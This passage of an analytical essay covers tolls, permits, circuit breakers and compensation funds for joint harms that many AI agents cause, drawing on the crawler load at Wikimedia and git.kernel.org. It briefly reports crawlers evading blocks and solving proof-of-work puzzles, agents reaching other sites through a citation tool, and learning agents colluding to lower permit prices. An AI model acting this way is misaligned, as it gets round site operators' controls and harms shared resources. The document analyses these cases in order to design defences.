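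Under the philosopher Derek Parfit's approach, the duty to hold back falls on the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, the 20 people who released chemical A. This restricts the fewest people, but Kahn objects that a single person who ignored the duty would still cause the deaths. It also seems unfair to burden those 20 just because more people happened to choose the other chemicals. Kahn prefers a principle based on Julia Nefsky's work, under which all 90 should hold back as long as the outcome is undecided and holding back could help prevent it.

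This duty has a gap. If three operators are certain to send 10 thousand each to the database that crashes at a load above 25 thousand, the fourth cannot help prevent the crash, so the duty lets it send as much as it likes. Kahn fills much of this gap with a duty to organise, which requires people to work with others towards an institution that prevents the harm reliably, efficiently and fairly. Operators could press for request limits, offer to install meters, or support a regulator that required both. Kahn leaves open whether this duty falls on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those best able to help, or everyone.

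This partly answers the careful operator's complaint. An operator that sent only 5,000 requests but fought every attempt to set a limit is not entirely innocent, and a modest collective charge on it seems fair. An operator that held back and also tried to organise the others has done all that Kahn asks, which is to take steps towards a solution and respond to what others do. Kahn does not blame people if the others refuse to cooperate.

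The owner could protect operators who did nothing wrong by giving those that keep verified logs the free allowance of 5,000 requests. But small companies that behaved well and could not afford logs would still owe the ambient tax, unless the owner helped pay for their records.

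## Can the harm be prevented without finding out who caused it?

A careful operator pays for what other operators do only when its bill depends on the total. The database's owner could instead let requests through only if the sender pays 5 per thousand in advance. Each operator would then send 5,000 requests, the best amount, and the careful operator would pay 25 whatever the others did. The owner would not need to know who sent what, so payment could be anonymous. An operator would gain nothing by using extra names, because sending 500 requests under each of ten names would cost the same as sending 5,000 under one.

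The toll works this well because every request does the same damage, which is rarely true of real requests.

### When requests differ in harmfulness

Suppose a combined query fetches as much data as two ordinary requests but puts as much load on the database as three. If access is free, operators have no reason to combine their requests. At a toll of 5 per thousand queries, combining them halves the bill for the same data. Each operator then sends 3.75 thousand combined queries, which fetch as much as 7.5 thousand ordinary requests. The load rises to the equivalent of 45 thousand ordinary requests and the damage to 253, so the group's net gain is −66, compared with 0 under free access.

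A charge on the total load would not have this effect, because a thousand combined queries would cost 15, while the two thousand ordinary requests they replace would cost only 10. The owner could also set a higher toll for combined queries if it knew about them and how much work they caused.

A flat toll causes fewer problems if operators cannot switch. If two operators' requests each cause 1.5 times the normal load and the other two operators' requests each cause half the normal load, a flat toll of 5 still produces a net gain of 100, compared with the 111 that tolls matched to the load would produce.

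*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares two ways to tax data centres that drive up their neighbours' energy bills. A tax on electricity encourages a company to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier use. Utilities already measure electricity, but taxing AI use would also require knowing how much of that electricity was for AI, which is much harder to tell. Companies may also move to places with lower taxes.

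### AI crawlers on public websites

A version of the database problem already occurs on public websites. AI companies and others run crawlers, programs that copy large numbers of web pages, often to train AI models. Many operators overload the same sites, and most of those operators are hard to identify.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos grew by 50% from January 2024 to April 2025, largely because of crawlers. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains why counting requests understates the problem. People tend to read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies in data centres near them. Crawlers also visit obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre at greater cost. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this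 expensive traffic, which is about three and a half times as much per page view as people caused.

The extra load from crawlers can also cause harm later. After the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of a 1980 debate, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, which slowed pages. Wikimedia builds its network to handle such surges, but crawlers had used up some of the spare capacity. It would make little sense to ask which crawler caused the slowdown.

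Even when a suspect is identified, its role in the harm can remain uncertain. Wikimedia found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, but it could say only that these had potentially contributed to a partial outage in May 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

Crawlers have also become better at hiding. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes this happening at git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. At first the crawlers identified themselves, so administrators could block them by name. Then they posed as ordinary browsers, so the administrators blocked their internet addresses, and later whole networks. Finally the requests came from millions of home and mobile connections. Each address made four or five requests and never returned, so blocking it was pointless.

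Blocking still works against crawlers that reuse their addresses. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) tested an automatic blocklist on 20 days of traffic to a small organisation's server and estimated that it cut the workload by 94%. The estimate assumes that every request takes the same time to answer, but Wikimedia's figures suggest this is a poor assumption for crawlers.

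### Making every visitor solve a puzzle

The administrators of git.kernel.org then installed Anubis, a program that works without identifying visitors. It makes each visitor's computer solve a mathematical puzzle before the site will respond. According to a notice on ibiblio, a digital library that also uses Anubis, the work is negligible for one visitor but adds up for anyone copying a site in bulk.

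The visitor's computer has to find a piece of text that a standard formula turns into a code starting with a set number of zeros. Each extra zero makes the puzzle about sixteen times harder. Requiring four zeros stopped the crawlers for a few months before they returned and solved the puzzle, and requiring five stopped them for a few more months before they solved that too. By August 2026 the site received about 6 million requests a day for pages showing individual changes to the source code. The puzzle stopped 66% of them, but 33% got through. Ryabitsev estimates, using generous assumptions, that only about 2% of the traffic is legitimate. Of the site's 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 are used only to prepare pages for crawlers.

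So requiring visitors to solve a puzzle has had an effect, but operators who value the data enough will have their crawlers solve it. Making the puzzles even more difficult would also burden human visitors, since a phone already takes several seconds to solve the harder puzzle and gets uncomfortably warm.

A puzzle also wastes the computation that visitors spend on it. Suppose the operators in the database example had to spend 5 on computation for every thousand requests. They would cut back to 5 thousand requests each, and the damage would fall from 200 to 50, but they would spend 100 on puzzles, which cancels the remaining net gain. With these numbers, the same happens at any difficulty, because every reduction in damage costs the operators an equal amount. The puzzle protects the owner at the operators' expense, whereas a toll in money would leave the group with 100.

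### Cheaper routes and paid access

A website can also offer crawlers a less harmful way to get the same data. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor replying to Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that Wikimedia had provided no bulk download of its images and videos for over a decade, so anyone who wanted all of them had to request each file separately. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk.

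The Linux site's experience supports Mueller. Anyone can download the complete history of the code with a single command, but crawlers request its 1.48 million changes page by page, often repeating this for some of the 922 near-identical copies on the site. A fee per request would give the crawlers' operators a strong reason to use the download. However, Ryabitsev says the site usually goes down because badly designed testing software downloads the code from 20 machines at once, and a flat fee would cost that software's operators almost nothing.

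Heavy users of Wikipedia can pay for a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, and in March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits on how fast anyone can use its data interfaces. Petrillo and Müller warn in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that because anyone can pretend to be a particular bot, such limits can affect all users of the data, even those who cause no trouble. A limit per address also does little against an operator with a million addresses.

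In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of the web, began testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers for each page. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes an open alternative that any website could run itself. The site publishes prices that depend on the page and the purpose, such as $0.002 per request for training. A crawler signs each request and attaches payment, and the site returns a signed receipt. In tests, the checks added less than a millisecond per request. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system can neither force a crawler to sign nor verify its stated purpose. A site can refuse unsigned requests for some pages, but ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so protecting every page this way would shut out human readers.

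There is little evidence so far on whether paid access reduces the load from crawlers. According to *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), most publishers have no records of what crawlers would pay, so the paper bases its prices on how often crawlers visited each article when access was free.

The price may also end up serving to pay writers rather than to protect servers. In July 2026 Cloudflare started to replace payment per page crawled with payment each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. It argued that a page might be crawled once and then cited thousands of times, according to PPC Land. That may be a fairer way to pay writers, but the operator of a crawler that overloaded a site and never used the pages would owe nothing. A website that wants to do both probably needs two prices.

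### A fee for adding redundant data

Agents can also degrade a shared resource by what they add to it. Tomašev and colleagues consider a database that many AI agents search. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, the others' searches become slower and less accurate. The researchers propose a fee on each new entry that rises with its similarity to existing verified entries. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add something new and verifiable.

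The database can calculate this fee as soon as an entry arrives, without waiting for a bad search result and tracing it to its source. But similarity is only a rough guide to harm. A second report that independently confirms the first is redundant but may be very useful, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable. An agent could also reword a duplicate to make it look new.

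The fee also depends on which agent reports first. If one agent publishes a false price and another copies it, the copy is the redundant entry, so unless the database checks the first report, the copier pays more than the agent that made the mistake. The Shapley value for harms that build up in sequence instead gives the first agent the largest share.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage them from flooding each other with offers or queries. The tax requires even less information than the fee on data, but it falls equally on useful and harmful messages.

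### Caps with tradable permits

The owner could fix the quantity instead of the price. It could auction 20 permits an hour, each good for a thousand requests, and let operators resell them. If the operators bid competitively, the result is the same as with the toll. The price settles at 5, because at that price they want exactly 20 permits in total.

A toll and a cap have different effects when the owner misjudges demand. Suppose requests become more valuable, so that an operator's first ones are worth 14 per thousand instead of 10. At a toll of 5, each operator now sends 9 thousand requests, while a total cap of 20 thousand still holds each to 5 thousand. The ideal is now 7 thousand each, so the toll allows too many requests and the cap too few. Both produce a net gain of 180, compared with 196 at the ideal.

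A cap is much safer than a toll when harm has a threshold. Suppose the database crashes once the load passes 25. With the original operators, a toll of 3.75 keeps the load at exactly 25. If requests become more valuable, the same toll lets the load rise to 41 and the database crashes. A cap of 25 prevents this no matter how much the requests are worth. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman explained the general principle that limiting quantities works better than setting prices when marginal harm rises steeply compared with how fast the marginal benefit falls.

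Ng and colleagues simulated emission permits for two oil refineries, one of which polluted twice as much per unit of output as the other. With no charge for emissions, the two refineries would emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day. A fixed price of $190 per ton would cut this to about 29,000. The researchers then capped emissions at 15,000 tons and sold permits in five daily auctions, in which the winner paid the loser's bid. When each refinery bid what the permits were worth to it, the average price was about $750.

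Learning programs bid less simply. The researchers had two of them place the refineries' bids, using the same trial-and-error method as the early pricing agents. The average price fell to about $100 when the researchers rewarded each program for its own refinery's profit, and to zero when they rewarded both for the joint profit. The programs never communicated, and each saw only how many permits both refineries held.

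The second result is unsurprising because the researchers had in effect told the two programs to act as a cartel. The first is more worrying for an auction among independent operators. In both cases, the collusion took money from the permit seller without raising emissions above the cap, whereas under an ambient tax with a subsidy, colluding operators empty the database.

A permit system still needs a way to refuse requests that lack a permit. Ng and colleagues say there is no fundamental way to enforce such a system on powerful agents outside platforms built for it. Giving free permits to every registered name would also reward operators for registering under several names, whereas auctioning the permits would not.

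In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for the computation that AI companies use to answer their customers. Companies would receive them free, based on how much computation they do and an energy-efficiency benchmark, and efficient ones could sell their surplus. In their model, each company uses less computation than it would without permits. However, a company's allowance is fixed in the model, whereas under the proposed formula an efficient company could get more permits by running more computation, unless the regulator bases permits on past years or limits the total.

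Requiring permits for computation is also too indirect a way to prevent most joint harms, because answering a question about poetry may take as much computation as planning to flood somebody's website with requests.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. Tomašev and colleagues want something similar for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden increase in transactions, and respond in stages. It might start by raising fees or slowing down the fastest agents, and in an emergency it would pause all nonessential activity. Trading would resume once overseers had understood and contained the problem.

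A case from financial markets suggests that harm can sometimes be limited without first finding out who caused it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, while automated traders rapidly passed contracts back and forth. An automatic safeguard paused all trading in the most important stock-index futures contract for five seconds, without anyone having to work out whose program was responsible. Prices stabilised and then began to recover, according to the joint report that the two American market regulators published that year.

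China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Within four trading days the market had closed early twice, the second time in under half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors who feared being locked in had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model, in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

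American exchanges leave a wider gap between thresholds. They pause trading when the market falls 7% or 13% and close when it falls 20%. In March 2020 they paused four times, but the market never fell to the second threshold. These episodes cannot show what would have happened without a breaker, but they suggest that the spacing of the thresholds matters.

Halting only part of a system can cause problems elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Funds became harder to price when trading in the shares they held had stopped. AI agents that rely on each other's services could have similar problems if only some of them are halted.

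For the database, a simple breaker would answer the first 20 thousand requests each hour and refuse the rest. This would limit the damage to 50, but operators would race to send their requests first. If the two fastest sent 10 thousand each and the others got nothing, the net gain would be 50, half of what 20 auctioned permits would produce. The rush would also concentrate the hour's load in a few minutes. An operator could use up the allowance on purpose to keep its rivals out.

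A breaker gives each operator little reason to hold back, because a halt affects everyone and the operator that triggered it bears only part of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues suggest hiding the details of monitoring from the agents, which would make it harder for them to race towards a known limit. Raising the price gradually before stopping anything would probably help more. A breaker is no use against harms that persist without any sudden change, such as high prices.

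### Paying victims without finding fault

Some joint harms will happen anyway, and a common fund can compensate the victims without anyone tracing the cause. The fund's effect on behaviour depends almost entirely on how it collects its money. The table shows four ways to finance a fund that pays for all the damage to the database.

| What each operator pays | Requests each (thousands) | Damage | Net gain |
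|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee of 50 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| A quarter of each hour's damage | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 3.33 per thousand requests, just enough to cover the damage | 6.7 | 89 | 89 |
| 5 per thousand requests, with the surplus going to the treasury | 5 | 50 | 100 |

Like pooled insurance with equal premiums, the fixed fee gives operators no reason to send less. Even if an insurer cannot tell how risky each operator is, it could refuse to cover those that do not limit their agents.

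American nuclear power plants share the cost of a serious accident after it happens. Under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors owe a retrospective premium of up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, whoever was to blame. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. For the worst accidents, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. No accident has yet triggered the retrospective premiums. Private insurance covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

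The scheme covers about 95 reactors, so an operator pays roughly one cent per reactor it owns for each extra dollar of damage in the shared layer. This is the equal split again, and by itself it deters almost nothing. The risk of losing a plant worth billions gives a reactor operator a much stronger reason to be careful, but the operator of a few AI agents faces no such risk.

Sharing the consequences can still lead operators to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), traces the institute's influence to the fear that another accident anywhere would threaten every operator. Operators feared losing public and political support at least as much as higher premiums. They were also few and licensed, and could not leave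 quickly or reappear under another name, unlike the operators of AI agents on an open website.

No-fault funds give up deterrence to make compensation reliable. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines with money from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against. A British scheme set up in 2014 pays people with mesothelioma who cannot trace the employer that exposed them to asbestos or that employer's insurer. Today's insurers fund the scheme through a levy, which cannot deter exposures that often happened decades ago under other insurers' policies.

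The evidence is mixed on whether removing liability makes people more careless. Several American states replaced part of drivers' liability for accidents with no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that this led to more traffic deaths, while David Loughran (2001) found no clear effect on accidents. But drivers risk their own lives in a crash and the operator of a pricing agent does not, so replacing the operator's liability with a fund could well have a larger effect.

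Full compensation can make victims less careful too. A database owner that recovers every loss has less reason to store copies of popular answers or to offer a bulk download. A fund could pay slightly less than the full damage, or pay only owners that took these steps.

### Knowing in advance where harm will come from

All these measures require someone to decide beforehand what to count, limit or insure. The toll works because the owner already knows that requests overload the database. Permits need a sensible total, a circuit breaker needs a warning sign, and a fund needs a list of covered harms and operators who will pay into it.

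AI agents often do things that nobody would have put on such a list. Greig reports that Wikimedia investigated OpenAI's agents and found that some had tried to use a citation tool and a public note-taking service to fetch data from other websites. A toll on page views would not have covered either use. Taxing every tool that an agent might misuse would burden many harmless users.

Preventing harm is harder with the pricing agents. A regulator could limit how often they change prices, or stop them from seeing a rival's full price history. But buyers benefit when sellers react quickly to a competitor's price cut, and price histories can support either competition or collusion. In the experiments, no single input reliably predicted an overcharge.

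A charge on the outcome avoids this difficulty, because operators pay for the harm however their agents cause it. But it works only if someone can measure the outcome and bill the operators. Administrators of websites visited by millions of disguised crawlers have no one to bill, so they learn which activities to restrict from repeated overloads. The Linux site's administrators are now turning off features that take a lot of computing power, so developers who use the site anonymously are losing them too.
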